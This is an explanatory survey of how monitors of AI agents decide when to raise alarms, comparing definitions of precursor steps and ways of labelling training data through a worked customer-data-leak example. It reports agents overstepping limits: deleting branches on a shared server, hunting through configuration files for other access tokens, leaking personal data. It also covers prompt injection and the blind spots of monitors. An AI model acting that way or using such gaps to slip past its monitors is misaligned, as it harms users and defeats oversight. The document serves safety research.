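# How Early Should a Monitor of AI Agents Raise an Alarm?

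## What does an agent monitor see, and when can it still act?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, query a database, change files or send messages. A monitor is a separate model or program that reads what the agent does and can raise an alarm, ask a question or stop an action. Companies use monitors partly because people are poor at checking agents' actions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many click without reading. Agents also work for longer without a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

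A monitor that waits for the harmful action may act too late, but reacting to every ambiguous sign stops a lot of harmless work. How well a monitor can avoid both mistakes depends on what it can read at each moment and what it can still prevent.

### The loop of action and result

An agent works in a loop. The user makes a request, and the model proposes an action, usually a call to a tool with particular arguments. The software around the model executes the call, the tool returns a result, and the model reads the result and proposes its next action. One action together with its result is a step. The full record, from the request to the last result, is a trajectory, or run.

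*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) writes the history before step t as a list of pairs, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), … (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where a is an action and o is the observation that came back. A live monitor has only this history, the request and perhaps the next proposed action. The run so far is called the prefix, and the monitor can only guess what comes after it.

Here is a run that will serve throughout, adapted from an example by Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and send the summary to a consultant outside the company. The agent then

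1. searches the customer database,
2. reads customers' emails, which contain personal details,
3. saves the details to a working file,
4. drafts a summary,
5. attaches the working file to a message addressed to the consultant,
6. sends it.

The company has now leaked its customers' data. The task called for searching, reading, saving and sending, so a monitor that judged each action without its history would probably approve all six. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this pattern safety drift. The monitor needs the prefix to detect the leak because the leak results from the sequence of actions.

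In practice, the monitor may get less than that. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that receives the task, the access policy, a shortened view of the earlier records and the proposed action. The monitor in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into a bad decision, and the tool results because hostile text enters through them. In the run above, such a monitor would never read the emails from step 2. It would first see the personal details at step 3, and only if the agent wrote them out in its command instead of copying them with a script.

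### Before the action, just after it, or after the run

A monitor can run at three moments. The first is before an action executes, when the monitor has the prefix and the proposed action but not the result, and can still prevent everything the action would do. It also has options other than blocking. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phone-operating agents in which one model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke. Low-risk actions go ahead, and for the others a second model chooses between asking the user to confirm, sending the agent back to reconsider, and aborting. The drawback of checking before execution is that every action has to wait. When Dhodapkar and Pishori used a language model as the judge, the check took about 0.6 seconds per step.

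Just after an action, the monitor can also see the result, but it can no longer prevent the action. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns developers that any files written or network requests sent "have already taken effect" by this point. A check can still replace the result before the agent reads it, or stop the run before the next action. If a web page contains an instruction meant to hijack the agent, a monitor can't detect it until the agent fetches the page, so the earliest chance to catch it is after the page is fetched and before the agent reads it.

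After a run ends, the monitor has the whole record, including the outcome, so the run is easiest to judge at this point. But the monitor can no longer prevent anything in that run. People can still use its finding to limit the damage, for instance by cancelling a leaked password, or to change the rules for later runs.

A check before step 6 still stops the customer data from leaking. If a monitor runs only after each action, its last chance to stop the leak is right after step 5.

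### Which actions someone can take back

A late alarm is only a nuisance if somebody can still undo the action, but otherwise it is a failure. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible if the software running the agent can undo it alone, from a recent snapshot. A database change with a rollback is therefore reversible, while an email, a public post and a deletion from somebody else's storage are not. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds a middle category of actions that can be offset but not erased, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation.

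*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most exact account, setting three conditions for full restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state completely. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the last condition because deleting it doesn't change what the recipient has read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, whether or not the sender can delete it.

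Undoing an agent's actions can cause new harm. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy recovered the original text exactly but also erased anything a colleague had written since the copy was made.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's model Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the run. If the estimate is close to right, a developer could reserve the strictest check for irreversible actions and rarely interrupt anyone. But a developer can learn little from it about where a run starts to go wrong. In the customer-data run, steps 1 to 5 all happen inside the company, where somebody could still delete the working file or remove the attachment. Only step 6 is irreversible,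 and it is harmful because of what the agent did in the first five steps.

### Where the harm comes from

How early a monitor can detect harm depends on where the harm comes from. Feng and colleagues, following earlier work on agents that operate computers, distinguish deliberate misuse by the user, instructions planted in material the agent reads, and the agent's own misbehaviour on a harmless task. Any of these could produce the same six steps.

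Suppose an employee asks the agent to collect customers' personal details and mail them to a private address. The evidence is in the request itself, so a monitor can object before step 1, which is the earliest a warning can come. If the user words the request innocently, the monitor doesn't have that early evidence.

Suppose instead that the request is innocent and one of the customer emails contains a line telling the agent to forward its working file. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text from a third party for an instruction. The first sign appears in the result of step 2, but it is less clear what that sign proves, since many agents will read such a line and ignore it. *AgentDoG2* (2026) instructs its judge that a harmful request or an injected instruction "is not enough by itself" and that the verdict must rest on what the agent did. That rule is easy to apply to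 a finished run, but a live monitor at step 2 has no response from the agent to assess yet. This is perhaps why Anthropic's system responds to suspicious tool results by adding a warning to what the agent reads and letting the run continue. *AgentDoG* (2026) also lists another route of attack, compromised tools that return false information, where the monitor may find no suspicious instruction to flag.

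Agents also cause harm when nobody is trying to make them do so. In these cases the request and the material are harmless, and the evidence is a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent does. Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents, which go further than the user would approve, from agents that misjudge what an action will affect, and from a misaligned model with a goal of its own. In one case from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project, and the agent issued a command deleting branches on the shared server. A monitor would have had little to notice before that command. In another case, an agent hit a login error and began searching systematically through configuration files for other access tokens. A monitor could spot that search before the agent used a token it found.

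The customer-data run, as described above, belongs with the agent's own errors. Nothing in it is plainly wrong before step 5. Saving the details at step 3 is at most a hint, because agents save working files all the time.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Recall is the share of harmful cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, a recall of 13.6%. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, a recall of 89%.

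A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall, so recall needs to be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real traffic from its own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The sample of 52 is small, but the gap fits the point about origins, since in most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it.

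The false alarm rate and recall both depend on whether one counts steps or runs. If a monitor raises false alarms on 0.4% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, a harmless run of 50 steps has a chance of 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%, of at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the share of affected runs lower. For recall, Mou and colleagues count the harmful tool calls that the monitor identifies, while Gu and colleagues count a run as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step. A monitor that catches only the last of three harmful calls in a run has a recall of one third when counting calls and 100% when counting runs.

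Someone who receives an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be real. That is precision, the share of alarms that concern truly harmful runs, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of runs that are harmful before any monitor looks at them. With recall r, false alarm rate f and base rate b, all counted per run,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on 72 runs, of which 38 (53%) ended in a violation. The monitor flagged 36 of those 38 and 4 of the 34 safe runs, so nine in ten alarms were real. Suppose a company used the same monitor, with the same error rates, where only one run in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 runs, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag nearly 11,800 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, because harmless runs would be so much more common than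 in the test.

### The same run without the leak

The harmful run could have a benign twin, a run with the same request and the same first four steps. At step 5 of the twin, the agent attaches only the summary, and at step 6 it sends what the user asked for. Gu and colleagues included such pairs in their training data, matching each harmful run to a harmless variant that differs in a single permission, recipient, action or fact about where something came from. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tries to predict when agents will fail at their tasks, also shows runs that begin the same way and end differently.

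The two prefixes are identical through the end of step 4, so until then any monitor is equally likely to flag either one. An alarm at step 2 would prevent the leak, but it would also block a report that the user was entitled to send, an objection that Gu and colleagues raise about a similar case. At that step, a monitor could at best estimate how often runs that begin this way end badly.

A monitor can tell the two runs apart at step 5 only if it reads the attachment. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor records which tools the agent calls and how sensitive the data is, but it cannot check what a message contains, so it records both runs as an email sent after reading personal data. A monitor that reads the attachment can let the twin through and stop the leak, but it can do this only at the checks at steps 5 and 6, and anyone it alerts has very little time to respond.

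## What makes a step a precursor to harm?

At step 5 of the customer-data run, a monitor has almost no time left. It would have more if it treated an earlier step as a warning. Broadly, a precursor step is any step before the harmful action that gives evidence of the harm or helps bring it about. People who train and test monitors have proposed several more exact definitions, and the precursor in the customer-data run ranges from step 2 to step 6 depending on which one is used. One group of researchers doubts that such a step always exists.

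### Signal, boundary and last preventable step

Gu and colleagues mark three steps in every harmful run. The signal, s, is the first step at which the risk is visible from the prefix. The boundary, b, is the step that violates the policy. The last preventable step, h, is the latest one at which an intervention still prevents the harm. These steps always come in the order s ≤ b ≤ h. A monitor should intervene at every step from s to h. It should ask a question at steps from s until just before b, and stop the agent at b or any later step.

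The language model that labels the runs uses narrower criteria. A signal must be something the agent does that shows concrete intent or preparation, so a risky request or a hostile web page is not enough. If the agent does nothing suspicious before it crosses the boundary, the crossing step also counts as the signal. Gathering information doesn't cross the boundary just because the agent misuses it later, so steps 1 and 2 of the customer-data run don't cross it.

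The last preventable step in that run is clearly step 6, when the agent sends the file. The boundary is harder to place. If the policy forbids disclosing personal data to outsiders, only step 6 violates it. But under the labelling instructions, an action also counts if it "materially enables" the harm or commits the agent to it, and attaching the file at step 5 does both. The signal is also step 5, unless the labeller treats saving the personal details at step 3 as preparation. Placing the signal at step 3 gives the monitor two steps, rather than none, in which to check why the working file needs customers' names. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the start of the window is subjective, whereas the irreversible action fixes its end.

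In 512 pairs of runs, a harmful run and its benign twin share every record before the boundary. The training data favours the later signal in these pairs, because it labels every shared step as one where the monitor should let the agent continue and never includes a period for asking. The risk of stopping the harmless twin is a strong argument against blocking early, but a weaker one against asking early, because a question at step 3 would delay the twin without ending it.

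### The first hazard and the first open wrongdoing

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a landmark that leaves less to judgement, the first hazard step. This is the earliest proposed action that would trigger a concrete hazardous outcome if the agent carried it out. Annotators may not choose an action just because it looks sensitive or controversial, and if the record doesn't support a reliable choice, they leave the run out of the timing measurements. When an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it, the first hazard step is creating the link. In the customer-data run it is step 6, because no outsider can open the attachment until the message is sent.

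This says nothing about the earlier steps, so Lin and colleagues give those a training label based on distance alone. If the first hazard comes at step H, a step t that is at most three steps earlier gets the value

exp(−(H − t − 1) / 1.5),

and anything before that gets zero. With the hazard at step 6, step 5 gets 1, step 4 gets 0.51 and step 3 gets 0.26. Drafting an innocent summary therefore counts as about twice as risky as saving the personal details, only because it comes later, and reading the emails at step 2 counts for nothing. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, use an even simpler rule when they test for early warning. They label the single step before each harmful one.

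Such labels are less arbitrary than they look once a model has trained on many runs. At step 4 the harmful run is labeled 0.51 and its twin 0, although their prefixes are identical. If the training data contained equal numbers of both, the model's best output would be the average, about 0.26. The model would have learned how often a hazard soon follows such a prefix, and that estimate would change with the mix of runs in the data.

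*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 written runs in ethical and unethical pairs, divides an unethical run at the point where the wrongdoing becomes visible. It calls the first explicitly unethical action the overt exposure step and counts every earlier step as preparation. In one example, an agent that manages PhD admissions publishes the criteria, revises the weights in the marking scheme and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. An honest admissions process contains the same steps, but here the agent is preparing to preselect candidates with ties to particular staff. By this definition, the overt exposure step in the customer-data run is step 5, when the agent addresses a file of personal details to an outsider, and steps 1 to 4 are preparation.

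That word fits the admissions case better than ours. Each unethical run in *PreAct-Bench* has a hidden objective, and a language model wrote the steps to serve it. The customer-data agent had no such objective and was doing its job in steps 1 to 4. The benchmark's scores also show how much ordinary work resembles preparation. A judge model rated how closely each step served the hidden objective. Steps in unethical runs scored up to 79%, about twice as high as steps in ethical runs, which therefore scored around 40% even though they weren't written to serve that objective.

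### The mistake that someone could have corrected

Research on why agents fail at their tasks starts from a finished run and works backwards. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied teams of agents that had failed to answer practical questions. They define a decisive error through a thought experiment. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. Several mistakes may pass this test, in which case the earliest one counts. If Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, τ is the original run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with step t corrected, the decisive step is

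t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

To apply this to harm, let Z be 1 when the data leaks. Attaching only the summary at step 5 would have prevented the leak. Saving only the customers' comments at step 3 would also have prevented it, because the working file would then have been harmless to attach. Step 3 is therefore the decisive step, provided that saving the details was a mistake. If the decisive step didn't have to be a mistake, it would be step 1, since a search that left out personal information would have prevented the leak too.

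Whether a step counts as a precursor also depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues let the later actions adjust so that they are correct too, so fixing the earliest mistake nearly always rescues the run. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) lets the agents continue as usual, so they can make a new mistake. It also assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action at every step, which no live monitor has.

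*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for the latest such step instead. Shah's method keeps the run fixed up to some step, has the agent decide again from there many times, and counts how often the bad outcome returns. When the agent redoes an early decision, it also redoes all the later ones, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference. In the customer-data run this is probably step 5, because an agent that has attached the file will nearly always send it.

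This approach separates deciding on a harm from carrying it out. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and issues the refund. Shah treats the decision as the cause and the refund as its mechanical consequence. But a monitor that sees only tool calls may have no record of the decision, so the refund is the first thing it can block.

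Sometimes no single step is responsible. Suppose the leak happens only if the agent both saves the details and attaches the file. Each error looks fully responsible if we assume the other occurs, and almost irrelevant if we assume the other will probably be corrected. Shah divides the blame using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. On an artificial run where two errors were both necessary for the harm, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero to a third step. The total was close to the true value of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases.

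Two further definitions select different steps. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for robots that carry out laboratory experiments, attributes failure to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. Read strictly, that is step 6, since the agent could have removed the attachment until then. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judge to favour the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly and still introduced the error. That points to step 5, because at step 3 the agent knew that it was handling personal details, but perhaps not that it would attach the file. This definition is probably the fairest to the agent, and it comes closest to what a monitor could have known at the time.

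### A probability instead of a step

Dhodapkar and Pishori define a "point of no return" as a state from which the probability of a violation within the next five steps exceeds 0.85. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a chosen threshold. Both methods estimate the probability from records of earlier runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori need the five-step limit because, in their model, every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs indefinitely.

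Estimating the probability of reaching an unsafe state can reveal risks that no single action shows. Wang and colleagues describe a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. It must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Nothing unsafe has happened when it leaves, but the danger grows as time passes, so a monitor that waits for a suspicious action would have nothing to react to. The method requires an expert to specify the unsafe states beforehand, which is easier for an unattended stove than for misleading admissions criteria.

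In the customer-data run, the threshold probably falls at step 2. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's communication tasks, an agent in a state of only "mild" risk had an 85.1% chance of committing a violation within five steps. An agent is likely to reach that state by reading personal details. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% from any state, so reading a sensitive file could count as a precursor in one kind of job and not in another.

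The name "point of no return" is misleading, though, because a person could still prevent all of the harm at step 2. The figure means only that unsupervised agents usually went on to a violation. It also can't separate harmful communication runs from harmless ones, because all 100 communication runs in the data ended in a violation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, go further and question whether a decisive step exists. They argue that early context can plant a risk that later observations reinforce, often without any single action that settles the outcome, and they call step labels "conceptually incomplete". Their monitor estimates, after each step t,

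qₜ = P(the whole run ends unsafe | the first t steps),

and raises an alarm when qₜ passes a threshold. On this view the customer-data run has no precursor step. Its risk rises as the agent collects personal details and prepares to write to an outsider.

The admissions example fits this account well. But Li and colleagues train their monitor to produce a rising risk score, so a rising score is not good evidence that risk accumulates in general. The training gives little weight to early prefixes of unsafe runs and penalises the monitor if a later prefix doesn't score higher than an earlier one by a set margin. Their motivating example also has an identifiable signal. An agent setting up an emergency alert receives contradictory information about its urgency, and the ideal monitor warns as soon as the contradiction appears.

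For each definition, the table shows the result for the customer-data run, whether a monitor could apply the definition while the agent was still working, and whether it makes routine work look suspicious.

| Definition | Step in the customer-data run | Usable live? | Marks routine work as suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 5, or 3 if saving the details is preparation | Yes, with judgement | At step 3, yes |
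| Boundary | 5, or 6 on a strict reading | Yes, if the monitor knows the policy | Rarely |
| Last preventable step | 6 | Yes, if the monitor recognises both the harm and its irreversibility | Rarely |
| First hazard step | 6 | Yes | Rarely |
| Distance from the hazard | 3 to 5 | No, though a trained model can estimate it | Yes, including drafting the summary |
| Overt exposure step | 5, with 1 to 4 as preparation | The exposure yes, the preparation only in hindsight | Yes, everything before the exposure |
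| Earliest decisive error | 3 | No, it needs a known outcome and a correct alternative | Often |
| Latest step at which a new decision helps | Probably 5 | No, it needs repeated reruns | Rarely |
| Probability above a threshold | Probably 2 | Yes, given records of similar runs | Yes, where violations are common |
| Accumulating risk | None | Yes, as a score | Depends on the threshold |

### Evidence, cause and prediction

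The answers differ largely because the definitions mix three properties. A step is evidence of harm if it is more common in harmful runs than in harmless runs with the same history. It is a cause of harm if changing it would change the chance of harm. It predicts harm if harm is likely once the step has occurred, whatever the reason.

Reading the customer emails is a cause of the leak, since an agent that never read them would have had no personal details to send. But it is poor evidence of a leak, because an honest agent has to read them too. Luo and colleagues give an even clearer example, in which an agent creates an empty script and several steps later writes a harmful program into it. The attack needs the script, but an empty file gives a monitor almost no evidence of an attack.

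By contrast, an agent may state a harmful intention before acting on it. Suppose that at step 4 the agent writes that it will include the raw details so that the consultant can check the summary. This is strong evidence of a leak, but no data has moved yet. The first drafts of the unethical runs in *PreAct-Bench* also gave away the hidden objective, through phrases such as "frame as", and the developers replaced them with neutral wording.

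Such a statement can become a cause later, because an agent reads its own earlier words before it acts again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own thoughts or as messages from users, tools or memory. Changing only the apparent source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent's next action can therefore depend on where it thinks a statement came from.

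How well a step predicts harm depends not only on how strong the step is as evidence but also on the base rate of harm, as the precision of an alarm does. If a stated intention to include raw details were 20 times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, and one run in a thousand were harmful, the chance of harm after seeing it would still be only about 2%. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's communication tasks, by contrast, every run ended in a violation, so any step predicted one, even a step that was no evidence of a violation.

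A step may be common in harmful runs only because it is common in all runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed 24,000 agent runs and found that 84.9% of those in which an attack worked had received it through a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attack that way. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference between services and local files. They also cite an earlier catalogue of agent failures whose developers found verification failures in many successful runs.

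The distinction affects what a monitor should do after an alarm. Blocking one step prevents the harm only if that step is a cause and the agent doesn't find another route. Deleting the sentence about raw details might leave the agent just as likely to attach the file. Halting the whole run would prevent the leak in either case, but the user would also lose the summary. Drafting the summary is neither a cause of the leak nor evidence of it, so a label based on that step's position justifies only a closer look at the next step.

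### Which definition suits which response

The first hazard step and the last preventable step are best suited to blocking. Both concern the action the agent is about to take, so a monitor can assess it without forecasting several steps ahead, and the harmless twin can proceed as long as the monitor reads the attachment. The boundary also works where the policy is clear, and it would catch the customer data at step 5, before the message is ready to send. But waiting for a concrete hazard leaves little room for a slow or mistaken check. Lin and colleagues partly address this with two scores. Their system blocks an action when the score for immediate hazard passes a strict threshold, and it can hold an action for a more cautious response when weaker evidence has built up over the run.

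The signal is more useful for asking the user a question than for blocking the run. A question can rest on weaker evidence because a harmless run can resume after the answer, but it has to be about something specific. At step 3, a monitor could ask whether the working file needs customers' names, and the answer might prevent the leak. A probability is a weaker basis for a question, since a user can do little with the information that agents on similar tasks often leak data. The monitor could still use a high probability to decide when to read the next steps more carefully.

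The decisive error is the better guide for later investigation, because investigators can use hindsight. An investigator who traces the data leak to step 3 can change the agent's instructions so that it saves only comments, which would prevent similar leaks without any alarm. Reading the transcript alone is an unreliable way to find that step. The best automated method that Zhang and colleagues tested, with the models of the time, identified the decisive step in 14.2% of cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that even a careful judge can't tell from a completed transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent's situation at the suspected step, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

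Even restoring a saved state can go wrong. In one of their tests, saved states that matched exactly continued differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed all the differences.

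An investigation may also end without identifying a single cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes failures that form a chain, in which outdated information leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries out the plan faithfully, and a check catches the error late. It recommends recording the verdict as unresolved when the evidence can't separate the possible causes.

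An investigator who settles on step 3 already knows what happened at steps 5 and 6, so the finding doesn't mean a monitor should have raised an alarm at step 3. If a developer turned the finding into a rule against saving working files, the monitor would also flag the harmless twin at that step and many other agents that save personal details for legitimate reasons.

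## How are precursor steps labelled, and do the labels hold up?

The people and models that label training data often know how a run ended. Developers use their labels both to train a monitor and to measure how early it raises an alarm. If the label for step 3 reflects what happened at step 6, developers train and score the monitor using information it could not have had at step 3. How much this affects the labels depends mainly on how much of the run the labeller sees.

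### Labels from the whole run

Gu and colleagues start with collections of runs, each already labelled safe or unsafe. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the complete run and goes through the agent's actions in order. If the run is unsafe, the model gives the step numbers of the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step, and the labels "continue", "ask" and "stop" follow mechanically from those numbers. An attempt at something irreversible counts as the harm even if it fails, which makes sense for a monitor that has to decide before the result comes back. For example, step 6 would still be the harm step if the mail server had rejected the message to the consultant. When the model can't find support for a run's unsafe label, Gu and colleagues use the run to measure detection but exclude it from the timing results.

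A second model then checks each label. It receives the prefix and the proposed label, but not the run's original label or the first model's reasoning, and it can accept, revise or reject the proposed label. Gu and colleagues instruct it to look for typical mistakes, such as inventing a consent rule that the policy doesn't contain or treating a refusal as a violation. Software then confirms that every quote used as evidence appears in the prefix and that the label doesn't refer to later events.

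This procedure is careful, but the checker does not label independently. It knows which step the first model proposed as the signal, say step 3, and only has to decide whether that choice is defensible. A checker that knows where to look will often find something, and a labeller who saw the same prefix without the proposal might have marked nothing.

Luo and colleagues use a simpler rule for their command-line agents, which worked on 98 malicious and 96 benign tasks. In a malicious task, a step that directly carries out the attack counts as harmful and a refusal counts as harmless. The training data leaves out the other steps of malicious tasks, such as creating an empty script. In a benign task, every step counts as harmless. The labelling starts with a keyword search for dangerous commands and refusals, then two language models draft the labels and people correct them. The separate look-ahead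 label marks the step just before each harmful one and is used only for testing. The look-ahead test set contains no harmless steps, so a monitor that flagged every step would get a perfect score.

Leaving out the preparatory steps avoids guessing about them. But the rule for benign tasks fails on the customer-data run. The user's request was harmless, so the rule would mark all six steps as harmless, including the one that sends customers' personal details to an outsider. A monitor trained on such labels could learn to recognise attacks but would also learn to ignore an agent's own errors.

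*TRACES* and *PrefixGuard* derive their step targets from the outcome of the run instead. In the simplest version, every prefix of a run that ends in a leak is labelled "unsafe". Nobody has to judge each step, but the labels look absurd when viewed individually, because searching the database at step 1 gets the same label as sending the file at step 6.

Outcome labels make more sense as the raw material for a probability. Let y be 1 if a run ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. Then, over all runs that begin with the same prefix,

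average of y = P(harm | prefix).

This average is accurate for the prefix as long as the training runs have the same mix of harmful and harmless endings as real runs. But learning the average does not teach a model whether the prefix contained any sign of trouble.

### Labels from what was visible at the time

Feng and colleagues take the opposite approach in Phone-Harm, their test set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. Annotators see the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, but may not look at later screens or the outcome. They mark an action as harmful if it would violate the goal or "materially advance an unsafe outcome". For a subset used to check an automated judge, Feng and colleagues settled disagreements between annotators using a written manual.

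This prevents hindsight, but it also hides the earlier steps from the annotators. That probably has little effect on the labels in Phone-Harm, because Feng and colleagues wrote the tasks so that a single tap on a button such as "Send" or "Allow" reveals the harm. It would cause serious problems in the customer-data run. An annotator who saw only step 6 would see a message to the consultant with a file attached, which is what the user asked for. To recognise the leak, the annotator would have to open the file or know what the agent saved at step 3. Annotators should therefore see everything up to the current step and nothing after it.

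Labels can also draw on information that a live monitor wouldn't have, even without knowledge of the future. Feng and colleagues' automated judge works under the same restrictions as the annotators, but they give it a different prompt for each category of harm. In the prompt for misuse tasks, they tell the judge that the current task is deliberate misuse, which reveals much of the answer.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) allows for uncertainty with a third category. It splits each simulated run at important decisions into a prefix and a continuation. GPT-5.5 then labels the prefix as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarises the continuation. The monitor learns to predict this summary. Of the 75,180 prefixes, 45% are labelled safe, 25% unsafe and 30% potentially unsafe. The size of the last group suggests that using only safe and unsafe labels would hide a lot of doubt.

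However, Xiong and colleagues define the categories in two ways. When they describe the data, they call a prefix unsafe if it contains enough evidence that the run will lead to harm, and potentially unsafe if it shows real risk without explicit harmful intent. But they instruct the monitor to choose a category based on whether the rest of the run will, may or won't contain harmful actions. These definitions can give different labels at step 4 of the customer-data run, where the harmful run and its benign twin have identical prefixes. The two runs must get the same label if it depends on the evidence in the prefix, but the harmful run is unsafe and its twin safe if the label depends on what happens next.

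The instructions also define "potentially unsafe" to mean that harm is possible, not that the monitor lacks information, so a labeller who can't tell where a run is heading has no way to record that uncertainty.

### Labels that fade with distance

Lin and colleagues also label earlier steps using knowledge of what came later. If the hazard occurs at step H, an earlier step t gets the label exp(−(H − t − 1) / ρ), which shrinks with distance from the hazard. The hazard step itself gets 1. The horizon K is the number of steps the labels reach back, and a larger ρ makes them shrink more slowly. The table compares the labels from the earlier example, where K = 3 and ρ = 1.5, with those for K = 4 and ρ = 2.

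| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful run, K = 3, ρ = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful run, K = 4, ρ = 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign twin, either setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the emails now gets a label of 0.22, although nobody has learned anything new about them. Steps 5 and 6 get the same label because the formula subtracts one from the distance, so the labels don't distinguish attaching the file from sending it.

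The best output on a shared prefix is still the average of the two runs' labels. Lin and colleagues train the monitor with the usual loss for such labels, −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), where y is the label and p is the output. With equal numbers of harmful runs and twins, the average loss at step 4 is

−0.30 ln p − 0.70 ln(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 0.30. The best output would be 0.06 if only one run in ten were harmful, and 0.0006 if only one in a thousand were.

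In the balanced data, half of the runs with this prefix end in a leak, so the chance of harm is 50%, even though the score is 0.30. The score is lower because the label also shrinks with distance, and a different value of ρ would have produced a different score for the same risk. Such scores can still rank prefixes from less to more worrying, but a developer has to find out separately what a given score means in practice. Lin and colleagues do part of this by setting their alarm thresholds on safe runs, which helps limit how often the monitor interrupts harmless work but doesn't turn the score into a probability.

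### How hindsight changes a label

Step 3 of the customer-data run shows how hindsight affects a labeller. In this step, an agent saves customers' names and addresses to a working file. This looks like preparation to a labeller who knows that the file later went to an outsider, but like ordinary note-keeping to one who knows that only a summary went out. The action and everything before it are the same in both cases.

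A simple test of a set of labels is therefore whether identical prefixes have identical labels. The next table applies this test to the first four steps, which are the same in the harmful run and its twin.

| Labelling rule | Harmful run, steps 1–4 | Benign twin, steps 1–4 | Same labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from the whole run (Gu and colleagues) | Continue, or ask from step 3 | Continue | Only if the labeller doesn't treat step 3 as preparation |
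| Attack steps only (Luo and colleagues) | Harmless | Harmless | Yes, but the leak also counts as harmless |
| Outcome of the run | Unsafe | Safe | No |
| Current screen only (Feng and colleagues) | Probably harmless | Probably harmless | Yes |
| What the future contains (Xiong and colleagues) | Unsafe | Safe | No |
| Distance from the hazard (Lin and colleagues) | 0 to 0.61 | 0 | No |

Failing the test does less damage in training than in evaluation. A model trained on many conflicting labels can learn their average, as in the calculation above. But if a developer uses outcome labels to score a monitor on equal numbers of harmful runs and twins, no monitor can be right more than half the time at steps 1 to 4. The developer might conclude that the monitor is poor at early detection, even though those steps contained nothing to detect.

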